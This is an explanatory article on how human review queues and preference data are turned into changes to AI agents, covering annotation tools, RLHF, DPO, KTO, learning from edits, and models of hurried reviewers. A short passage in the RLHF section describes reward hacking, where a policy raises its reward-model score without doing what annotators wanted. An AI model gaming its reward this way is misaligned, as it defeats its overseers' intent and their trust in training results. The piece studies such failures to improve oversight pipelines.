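# Human Feedback Pipelines for AI Agents: Review Queues, Preference Data and How They Fail

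## How human judgements become changes to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as looking up records, writing to customers, editing files or moving money. Companies that run agents have people judge some of these actions, then use the judgements to change how the agents behave. This process, from action to judgement to change, is called a feedback pipeline. A reviewer is anyone whose judgement enters the pipeline, such as a support manager, a customer who clicks a thumbs-down or an engineer who stops a run halfway. Annotators are reviewers whom a company pays to label stored examples rather than review live decisions.

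Developers rely on these pipelines because good behaviour is often hard to specify but fairly easy to recognise. For example, nobody can list in advance every case in which a shop should refund a customer, but an experienced support worker can usually tell whether a particular refund was right. How much the agent improves then depends on what the worker saw, how long they had to review it, and how their judgement was used.

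### One refund from start to finish

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model that makes the decisions, tools for acting, and written instructions. One of its code samples is an order agent with tools for tracking parcels and starting refunds. Suppose a shop runs such an agent, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for 60 dollars back. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date, calls the refund tool and tells the customer that the money is on its way. It could have asked for a photograph before refunding the money. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in a given situation. The policy is usually a trained model, so nobody can simply read it.

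The shop's software stores a trace of the run: the customer's message, the agent's reasoning steps, each tool call with its result, and the final reply. In *Review Queues*, a post for the machine-learning toolkit MLflow, Kafrouni compares a trace to a receipt. A rule then picks some traces for people to look at, perhaps a random 2% of refunds plus every refund that led to a complaint. The kettle trace goes into an annotation queue, a managed list of traces for people to judge by answering set questions. Of the three reviewers who open the trace, two think the agent should have asked for a photograph, and the third sees nothing wrong.

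The three verdicts are recorded in a table, but they have not yet changed the agent. Someone has to combine them and decide how to use them. Suppose the shop adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to ask for a photograph when a customer reports damage. The team tests the new version on a set of old cases, including the kettle, and releases it if the results are satisfactory. The next time a customer reports a broken kettle, the conversation goes differently and produces a new trace.

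*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of roughly this kind at Airbnb. The "agent" in the title is a human support worker, who decides what to send after a language model drafts replies. Forty workers labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, alongside their ordinary work. For each case they compared two drafts, recorded whether they would use the preferred one and why, scored the documents the model had drawn on, and named any document it had missed. A human expert and a second language model then checked these labels against what the worker had written to the customer. An automatic filter removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the models that find and rank documents, and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. The company retrained the models on the remaining examples, tested them and put them back into service. This cycle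 takes weeks, whereas updates took three months when the company used spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool.

### Inside an annotation queue

Several companies sell queue software, and their manuals show what a queue consists of. In Datadog's *Annotation Queues*, part of a monitoring product, a person can filter traces by error, date or application and add them by hand, or an automation rule can add up to 5% of the new traces that match its filter. A queue holds at most 1,000 records, and the rule pauses when the queue is full. A shop that samples 2% of 10,000 refunds a week would fill an empty queue in five weeks unless someone removed records.

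The filter can select traces that are likely to contain problems. LangChain's *Use annotation queues*, written for a widely used set of agent-building tools, suggests traces with errors or low user scores, and Kafrouni mentions those on which an automatic grader was not confident. Older LangChain documentation also recommends a random sample, because user feedback may be poor or biased. A queue of complaints, for example, will contain few refunds that were too generous, since customers rarely object to those. There is a body of theory on the bias that comes from choosing which traces to review, and another on how many to send.

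Queue items also vary in scope. LangChain lets a team queue either a single run of the agent or the entire conversation. If the shop had already promised a replacement earlier in the conversation, the kettle refund may look quite wrong, but a reviewer who sees only the single run could miss this.

Each queue has a label schema, which lists its questions and permitted answers. Datadog offers yes/no questions, categories, numerical scores and free text, each with an optional pass/fail mark and a space for reasons. Databricks' *Collect structured human feedback with review queues* distinguishes "feedback" questions, which ask for a judgement (was this refund correct?), from "expectation" questions, which ask for the right answer (what should the agent have done?). A team can test future versions of the agent directly against the answers to expectation questions. When someone edits a schema in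 Datadog, existing labels stay as they were, so a team that tightens its definition of a correct refund ends up with labels based on both definitions in the same queue.

Databricks lets a team send items for review to a named person's queue or to a shared one. In LangChain, the team either sets how many reviewers must finish an item before it leaves the queue or names the reviewers who must. A reviewer can reserve an item so that two people don't work on it at once. Reviewers can't see each other's scores, but they can see each other's comments, so the second reviewer may read a remark such as "obviously fine" before judging the item. Datadog's review screen shows the results of automatic graders next to the trace, which may sway reviewers who are supposed to be checking those graders.

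When several people have labelled the same trace, Datadog has two methods for boiling their answers down to one. The first suggests a "final score", which someone with permission to manage the queue accepts or edits. The second runs automatically when a team exports the labels to a dataset. The two methods can give different results for the same answers:

| Reviewers' answers about one refund | Suggested final score | Value on automatic export |
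|---|---|---|
| Category: "too generous", "too generous", "correct" | "too generous" | empty |
| Score: 1, 5, 5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Yes/no, two reviewers: yes, no | blank | yes |

The suggestion and the export differ in the first row because the suggestion needs only a majority, while the export keeps only options that every reviewer chose. In the last row, a tie exports as "yes", so a disputed refund enters the dataset as correct if the question was "Was the refund correct?" and as a breach if it was "Did the refund break the rules?" Datadog keeps each person's original answers in the exported record, so a team can recompute the result by another method.

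Teams can export labels as a spreadsheet, with a row for each trace and a column for each reviewer's answer to each question, or as a dataset for testing. They need to do this before the labels expire. Datadog keeps a label for 90 days from annotation, or for the customer's ordinary trace retention period if that is longer.

### The forms of feedback

Review queues collect only some of the judgements people make about agents. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, including whether a person evaluates or instructs, and whether the system requested the feedback or the person volunteered it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A correction, which is a choice among all the things the agent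 might have done, can therefore convey far more than a thumbs-up, which is a choice between two options, but it takes more thought to give.

With agents it also matters whether the action has already happened when the person judges it.

| Form | Who gives it | When | Has the refund gone out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Annotator, manager or customer | After the run | Yes |
| Comparison | Annotator, or a worker offered two drafts | Once two versions exist | In one version at most |
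| Correction | Someone who knows the right answer | After the run, or while the action is on hold | Either |
| Approval decision | Operator or user on duty | Before the action runs | No |
| Intervention | Someone watching the agent | While the agent is acting | Depends on how far it got |
| Implicit feedback | Customer or worker going about their business | During or after the run | Usually |

Customer ratings are easy to collect but incomplete. Langfuse, another maker of monitoring software, warns in *User Feedback* that few users respond and that unhappy users are more likely to do so. Metz and colleagues add that a volunteered thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to reflect a strong reaction, so it should not count the same as an answer to a direct question. A system may also treat silence as agreement, but this is a guess about what those users thought.

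Comparisons produce preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better. The shop can refund the kettle only once, so at least one of the two versions has to be a draft or a test run. Comparisons also leave out some aspects of quality, as Airbnb's trial illustrates. When Zhao and colleagues trained the reply-writing model on replies that workers had marked as better or significantly better, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures overlap with the documents a human would cite, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that workers had also chosen to use, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation was 0.137. A plausible explanation is that a reply can read better while relying on the wrong documents, and a worker about to send it under their own name is more likely to notice. These results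 come from one company, and the citation scores are low throughout.

A correction shows what the agent should have done. In LangChain's queues, a reviewer can edit a run's output into a reference answer and save it. Airbnb's workers gave a related kind of correction when they named missing documents. In a test on about 2,000 cases, checks confirmed 76.5% of the missing-document labels that workers gave during the case and 63.9% of those they gave afterwards. The delay made almost no difference for the other three kinds of label.

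An approval decision is a reviewer's choice to allow or deny an action before it runs. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes software that pauses the agent at a tool call and gives the reviewer up to four options: approve the call, edit it, reject it with a reason, or respond in place of the tool. A reviewer who edits a refund from 60 dollars to 30 both approves and corrects the call, and the agent receives a note that a person changed it. Responding is meant for tools that ask the user something. If a reviewer mistakenly uses it to refuse a refund, the agent receives the refusal as a successful tool result and may tell the customer that the money has been sent.

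Intervention means stopping an agent or taking over from it while it is acting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that people shift from approving actions to intervening as they gain experience with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the person was adding missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the person had enough to continue alone. A pipeline that treats every interruption as a negative judgement of the agent's last action would mislabel that 7%, and probably some of the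 others.

Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system reads as a judgement. Langfuse gives the examples of an accepted suggestion, an edited draft and a closed ticket, which an application can record as they happen. The kettle customer may close the ticket because the refund arrived or because they gave up. (Metz and colleagues use "implicit" more widely, for gestures and spoken remarks as well.)

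### What the judgements can change

Suppose fifty reviewed traces show that the agent keeps refunding damage claims without asking for evidence. The shop can act on this in four places.

The quickest way to change an agent is to edit the text it reads. A shop whose agent handles refunds can rewrite the agent's instructions, put a few well-handled refunds into the prompt as examples, or add a missing page to its reference documents. The edit takes effect on the next run and is easy to undo. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, don't change, so the fix lasts only as long as the text is there and the model follows it.

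Human judgements can also change the automatic grader, a model that scores traces in place of a person. In Datadog's procedure, people score a sample of traces on the grader's own criteria. The team then looks for a pattern in the disagreements (too strict, too lenient, or a misread criterion) and rewrites the grader's prompt. Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* offers a similar comparison. Changing the grader doesn't immediately alter how the agent handles refunds, but it may affect which traces people see next month and which new versions of the agent pass their tests. Kafrouni describes using human verdicts to train a grader whose judgements then help to train the agent, so the grader's errors can also affect the agent's training.

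Reviews can also change the rule that decides which actions need approval. OpenAI advises giving each tool a risk rating based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and keeping people in charge of large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown. So the shop might start by holding every refund over 50 dollars, then raise the limit to 100 after a few hundred approvals without a rejection. Raising the limit is sound only if the reviewers were paying attention, and afterwards they no longer see refunds between 50 and 100 dollars.

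In LangChain's software, the rule is a short piece of code that checks whether the proposed call needs a pause. It runs again after the reviewer answers. If the second check finds that no pause is needed, the software ignores the answer, even a rejection, and the action goes ahead. For example, a rule that holds refunds once the day's total passes 5,000 dollars could stop applying when the total resets at midnight. A refund still waiting for review would then go out even if the reviewer rejected it.

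The last place to apply human judgements is the model's weights. The simplest method is to train the model to imitate good examples, such as corrected traces or refunds that reviewers approved. This method makes little use of bad examples. Reviewers mostly produce verdicts, and a rejection alone doesn't show what the agent should have done.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each attempt, the policy receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes choices followed by high rewards more likely. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a refund conversation has no score, and people cannot rate all of the huge number of attempts that training requires. Reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this problem by training a second model to predict how people would judge an attempt.

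Developers usually begin with a language model that has already been trained on worked examples. They have it produce two or more answers to the same request, and annotators pick the better one. For the kettle, one answer might grant a refund at once and the other ask for a photograph. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises that number for the chosen answer and lowers it for the rejected one. The reward model is not given the reasons for the choices, so if annotators happened to prefer the longer of two refund messages, length may be part of what it learns to reward.

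The reward model then scores the policy's answers to new requests in place of the annotators, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, partly because the reward model is unreliable for answers unlike any that people compared. A policy that finds such answers can raise its score without doing what the annotators wanted, which is called reward hacking. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current version's answers during training. Data produced by the version of the model being trained is called on-policy data.

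Human judgements are harder to turn into changes for an agent than for a chat model. A refund trace may contain twenty steps, and a reader can't tell from a verdict on the whole trace which step earned it. Metz and colleagues note that people can give feedback on a single action, a stretch of actions, a full episode or the agent's behaviour in general, and they call matching feedback to actions a challenge in itself.

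Some methods, such as ORPO, drop the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Zhao and colleagues used ORPO for Airbnb's reply-writing model.

### Testing and release

Whatever the shop has changed, it needs to know whether the new version is better before customers use it. Langfuse's *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets* recommends treating each negative rating as a possible test case, attaching the answer the user should have received, and testing every later change of prompt or model against the growing collection. LangChain's software can show paired runs from the old and new versions side by side, and reviewers mark one as better or the two as equal.

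Airbnb did both kinds of test. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33%, and the share of drafts that workers adopted rose by 4.5%. On stored cases, the retrained models also beat models trained on labels from the older spreadsheet process. But the stored cases were labelled using the new process, which gives an advantage to models trained on the same kind of labels, so this second result is weaker evidence. The shop's kettle test has a similar limit, because if the two reviewers were wrong to want a photograph, the new version will pass by repeating their mistake.

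## Theory: from one judgement to a training signal

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise or lower a number, but reviewers mostly give choices, verdicts and edits. The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs.

### From a choice to a score

Two possible replies to the customer with the broken kettle are A, which asks for a photograph, and B, which refunds the 60 dollars at once. We assume each reply has a fixed reward, r(A) or r(B), that measures how good reviewers consider it. Each time a reviewer compares the replies, they perceive each reward plus a random error and pick the reply that seems better.

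Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry model from this picture. Reply A wins when the error in B's favour is smaller than r(A) − r(B). If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, and

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

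The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the rewards means that reviewers choose A 50% of the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to find scores that make the recorded choices likely. Its loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

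Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8, and a reviewer chooses A. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.5), or 0.38, so the loss is 0.97. The loss changes by 0.62 per unit of either score, so a training step of size one raises A to 0.92 and lowers B to 0.18. The choice now has a probability of 0.68, and the loss is 0.39. Real training adjusts the network's weights, not the two scores directly, so the scores of similar replies change too.

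In the kettle case, two reviewers wanted a photograph and one did not. If they split the same way between A and B, the average loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals two thirds, which makes the gap 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If all three had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only other data or limits on training would stop the gap from growing. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose A, not how much the choice matters. Careless reviewers can produce a small gap between a good refund and a costly mistake.

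### Comparing scores across situations

Adding 100 to the scores of both kettle replies leaves the gap at 0.69 and every prediction unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same choices, and the same best policy, if they differ only by an amount that depends on the request. A reward model is therefore "not an absolute measurement device", in the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Comparisons can determine the differences between the scores of answers to one request, but not the level of those scores.

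This matters when a team compares scores from different situations. The shop might send every reply that scores below zero to an annotation queue, or keep the top-scoring 30% of its traces as training examples. The Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure that a kettle reply scoring 1.2 is better than a parcel-tracking reply scoring 0.4.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, compared reward models that learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt with models that also learned each prompt's average rating. They trained small models of both kinds on human-rated answers to 5,239 prompts, then had each model select the top 30% of answers to 1,123 other prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the first kind ranked answers within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but people had rated its selections 0.12 points lower than the second kind's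 selections on a scale from 0 to 4.

In practice the levels have some meaning, even though the loss does not constrain them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six published reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, by subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The levels evidently contained some information about which prompts had good answers. A team that wants a cut-off could check it against some absolute ratings, or use such ratings in training, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes.

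### From scores to behaviour

Once a reward model exists, developers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here x is a request, y is the policy's answer, and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. The number β controls how strongly drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can judge. According to Rafailov and colleagues, without the penalty the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

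This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model asks for a photograph 20% of the time and refunds at once 80% of the time, and the reward gap is the 0.69 from the three reviewers.

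| Penalty β | Share of replies that ask for a photograph |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With a heavy penalty, the agent still mostly does what one reviewer in three preferred, while with a light one it almost always does what the majority preferred. The developers who set β, the strength of the penalty, therefore have a large say in how the agent treats kettles, even though they may never review a case involving one.

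Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for real language models. Developers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, for example proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

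$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the request, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right).$$

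This holds in the kettle example. At β = 0.5, the share of photograph requests rose from 20% to 50% and the share of immediate refunds fell from 80% to 50%. Multiplying the difference log(0.5/0.2) − log(0.5/0.8) by β gives 0.69, which matches the reward gap found earlier.

DPO needs only stored comparisons and the two versions of the policy, so it is simpler and takes less compute than training a reward model and then running PPO. However, it can fail on answers that nobody compared. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The starting model splits its replies evenly between the first two and never gives the third, and the only data is that a reviewer preferred the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the policy stops giving the second answer, even if most of its replies move to the third. The penalised objective rules this out because the starting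 model gives the third answer zero probability.

Experiments comparing DPO with PPO have given mixed results. In their own tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. Zeng and colleagues report a later comparison on a public set of dialogue preferences in which GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the PPO model's answers better in 42% of cases and the DPO model's better in 30%. Developers can reduce the problem of uncompared answers by using on-policy data for DPO.

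### What current practice has kept

These methods took shape between 2017 and 2023. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the approach to train language models to follow instructions, and DPO followed in 2023. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) still covers Bradley–Terry reward models, the drift penalty and DPO. But it treats preference training as one of three parts of preparing a model for use, alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

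On tasks with checkable answers, a program replaces the reward model. Zeng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained its R1 model with test cases for code and known answers for mathematics. A version trained on these checks alone mixed languages in its replies, so the company added later stages that used examples and preferences. A shop could similarly use software to check that a refund matches the price paid, but people would still have to judge whether asking for a photograph was reasonable.

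Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular alternative to PPO. It samples several answers to one request, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average removes any constant that the reward model adds to the score of every answer to that request, so it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry leaves this constant undetermined.

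### Approve or reject

An approval decision concerns a single action, so it provides no pair to compare. The simplest way to learn from it is to train a classifier, which gives each action a score s and predicts approval with probability σ(s). The loss is −log σ(s) for an approved action and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a rejected one. A score of zero means an even chance of approval, so the scores have a fixed level, unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, which can all be shifted by the same constant without changing the predictions.

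If a reviewer approves whenever the perceived reward exceeds some threshold, the classifier learns the reward minus that threshold, so the level of its scores depends on the reviewer's standard. If reviewers are stricter about large refunds, a 500-dollar refund will score below a 20-dollar one even when both are equally correct.

An approval also doesn't record how the action compares with the alternatives. A reviewer who approves the immediate kettle refund may think that asking for a photograph would have been better or worse, or may not have considered it, and the record is the same in all three cases. Suppose two replies score 3 and 5 on the classifier's scale. Reviewers would approve them 95% and 99% of the time, so a team would need many decisions to notice a difference. If reviewers compared the two replies directly, they would choose the better one 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry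 model, given the same gap of 2. However, the preferred reply in a comparison may still be unacceptable.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train the policy directly on single verdicts. Kahneman–Tversky optimization takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each labelled answer, let r be log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the amount by which training has raised its log probability. The loss is

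$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] \text{ if approved}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] \text{ if rejected}.$$

The reference point z₀ takes the place of the missing alternative. It is defined as the policy's overall drift from the starting model, which the method estimates by pairing requests with answers to other requests in the same batch. If training doubles the probability of an approved kettle reply, r is 0.69. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0.2, the σ term rises from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.62. If the estimated drift has also reached 0.69, the term is back at 0.5, so the policy must favour what is particular to approved replies to gain anything.

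The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between approvals and rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a total weight on approvals of 1 to 1.5 times that on rejections. A shop with 950 approvals and 50 rejections would count each rejection 13 to 19 times as heavily as an approval, or more if avoiding bad refunds matters most.

In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. One test kept only one answer per request, which cut the training data by 72%. The KTO model's answers then beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model's answers, with margins of error of nearly 4 points on each. These results are weaker evidence about approvals than they seem, because the labels came from preference data. An answer counted as "desirable" because somebody had preferred it to another, so the labels contained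 information about alternatives.

KTO also handles labelling errors differently. An approved answer has almost no influence on training if the policy gives it a very low probability. This helps when the approval was a mistake, but it also means the agent fails to learn from correct approvals of unusual cases.

### Three readings of an edit

When a worker edits an agent's draft before sending it, that one edit can serve as a demonstration, a preference or a cost, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out.

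| Reading | What training does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Imitates the edited text | Users often edit all the way to a good answer |
| Preference | Favours the edited text over the draft | Edits tend towards better text, and the stored pairs cover what the new policy will write |
| Cost | Predicts how much editing a draft will need, and avoids costly drafts | The amount of editing reflects how bad the draft was, and is easy to predict |

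Imitation works less well when people only partly correct a reply. If a worker adds a request for a photograph but leaves a wrong delivery date in place, the model learns the wrong date as part of a good reply. The error bound that Misra and colleagues prove has one term that shrinks as data accumulates and another that more data doesn't remove. The second term depends on how far the starting model is from the best policy and how rarely users reach the best answer in one edit.

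Treating an edit as a preference requires only that the edit was an improvement. The key assumption, called the "balance equation", is that if the best policy would write one text four times as often as another, users are four times as likely to edit the second into the first as the first into the second. Misra and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using DPO on them. Training takes more data when the stored pairs cover the policy's possible answers poorly. Drafts that users leave alone contribute nothing, because the two texts in the pair are identical.

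The cost reading does use untouched drafts, counting them as zero cost, and its guarantee doesn't require the balance equation. But it measures cost by the size of an edit, which doesn't always reflect the edit's importance. Changing a refund from 60 dollars to 30 alters one word, while rewriting a clumsy greeting may alter ten. Misra and colleagues analysed this method mathematically but did not run it, because it was hard to implement.

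They tested the other two, and two ways of combining them, on summarising articles and writing emails. A language model played the user and edited drafts to fit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal tone. All the tests used a "strong" user, which fixed every departure from the preferences, rather than a "weak" one, which fixed a random selection. The early combination trained one policy on both losses at once. The late combination trained separate policies and then chose among them during use, favouring those whose drafts had needed less editing. The figures show the average amount of editing relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

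| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstration | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early combination | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late combination | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when it learned from half-finished edits. The theory doesn't explain why DPO produced worse summaries than no training at all when it learned from the strong user. Policies trained with DPO, alone or in the early combination, also tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, so Misra and colleagues had to trim the output.

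Combining the readings helped a lot on summaries. On emails, DPO alone needed less editing than either combination, though the difference between DPO and the early combination was negligible when both learned from the strong user. The late combination had a slightly smaller worst-case shortfall from the best method than the early one (0.159 against 0.161), but it has to try weaker policies on real users before it can drop them. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work, and people may edit less predictably than a model following a list of preferences.

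### Written comments

A reviewer can also write down what was wrong. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need opposite fixes. The paper's method trains the model to produce each answer given the comment it received, then asks the model for an answer that would attract a favourable comment. In early experiments, this matched or beat methods that use scores.

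Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculate how much comments can reduce the difficulty of learning a task. For a task with five steps and ten options at each, their bound on difficulty is proportional to 100,000 if the feedback only reveals whether all the steps were right, 50 if a comment identifies the first wrong step, and 5 if the comment also corrects that step. These figures describe a theoretical quantity, not the number of reviews needed. The bounds also require that the agent can interpret the comments and that the comments are right on average.

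### Assumptions behind the methods

The Bradley–Terry derivation starts from a fixed reward for each reply, so it assumes that reviewers have stable preferences. Annotation studies can test whether they do. Reviewers with different preferences may have no common reward function, even if each is perfectly consistent.

The question also has to be valid, meaning that it measures the quality the developers want. If annotators see only the two messages to the kettle customer and answer "Which reply is better?", their choices may reflect tone more than refund policy. The reward model will then learn to reward tone, even if the annotators answered carefully.

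Finally, the errors must be unrelated to the item under review. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines whether infinitely many comparisons would recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. With purely random errors of the Bradley–Terry kind, they would. But suppose reviewers consistently overrate apologetic wording by 0.5. If reply A is truly 0.3 better than an apologetic reply B, reviewers will choose B 55% of the time, and the reward model will rank B higher. Hurried reviewers who skip the same part of every trace also make such errors. Collecting more comparisons from such reviewers only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

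## Theory: what hurried and selective decisions leave out

The Bradley–Terry model predicts which option a reviewer will choose, but it has no term for how long they spent choosing. It also doesn't account for how cases were selected for review, which may have depended on a filter, a full queue or an earlier decision. Either omission can bias what an agent learns, even if all the reviewers have the same standards.

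### Evidence, drift and caution

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain both the outcome and the timing of choices between two options. It treats a decision as a build-up of evidence. Suppose a reviewer has to approve or deny the 60-dollar kettle refund before the money goes out. Their running total of evidence starts at zero. As they read, it tends to rise if the refund is justified and to fall if it isn't, with random ups and downs. The reviewer approves when the total reaches +a and denies when it reaches −a.

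The drift, m, is the average change in the total per unit of time. Clear cases have a large drift, positive for good actions and negative for bad ones, while borderline cases have a drift near zero. The boundary a measures the reviewer's caution, or how much evidence they want before answering. If the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2am}}.$$

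This is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, with 2am in place of the reward gap. The same formula covers comparisons if m is the difference between two replies' rewards. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that the drift-diffusion model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry when one ignores response times.

Time pressure lowers a. (Experiments on reviewers measure how much real deadlines matter.) For a good action with m = 1, the model gives:

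| | Careful reviewer (a = 1) | Hurried reviewer (a = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 88% | 69% |
| Average decision time | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Drift estimated by a fit that assumes a = 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The hurried reviewer takes a fifth of the time, and a fit that does not account for haste recovers only 0.4 of the true difference. The choices depend on a and m only through their product, so a clear case reviewed in haste produces the same pattern of choices as a less clear case reviewed with care. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even unlimited choice data cannot separate the two cases.

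If every decision is equally hurried, this does little harm. All the estimated rewards shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Training on rewards that are 0.4 times their proper size has the same effect as multiplying the drift penalty β by 2.5, and developers can lower β to compensate.

Haste that varies from item to item is worse. Suppose a refund with m = 1 arrives at the end of a shift, when a = 0.4, and a weaker one with m = 0.5 arrives in the morning, when a = 1. Reviewers approve the better refund 69% of the time and the weaker one 73% of the time, so the fit ranks the weaker one higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how the same person labels differently as their state changes during annotation. Most work on annotator bias concerns stable differences between people, and a team that only compares reviewers with one another could miss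 changes in how each reviewer labels over the day.

### A habit of approving

So far the reviewer has started halfway between the two boundaries. But someone who has approved the last forty requests may lean towards approving the next one before reading it. We can represent this habit by starting the evidence at a point z above zero. The chance of approval becomes

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1-e^{-2m(a+z)}}{1-e^{-4am}}.$$

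The table shows the errors for a bad action (m = −1) and an equally clear good one (m = 1).

| Error | Starting point | Careful (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the bad action | z = 0 | 12% | 31% |
| Approving the bad action | z = 0.3 | 23% | 77% |
| Denying the good action | z = 0 | 12% | 31% |
| Denying the good action | z = 0.3 | 6% | 6% |

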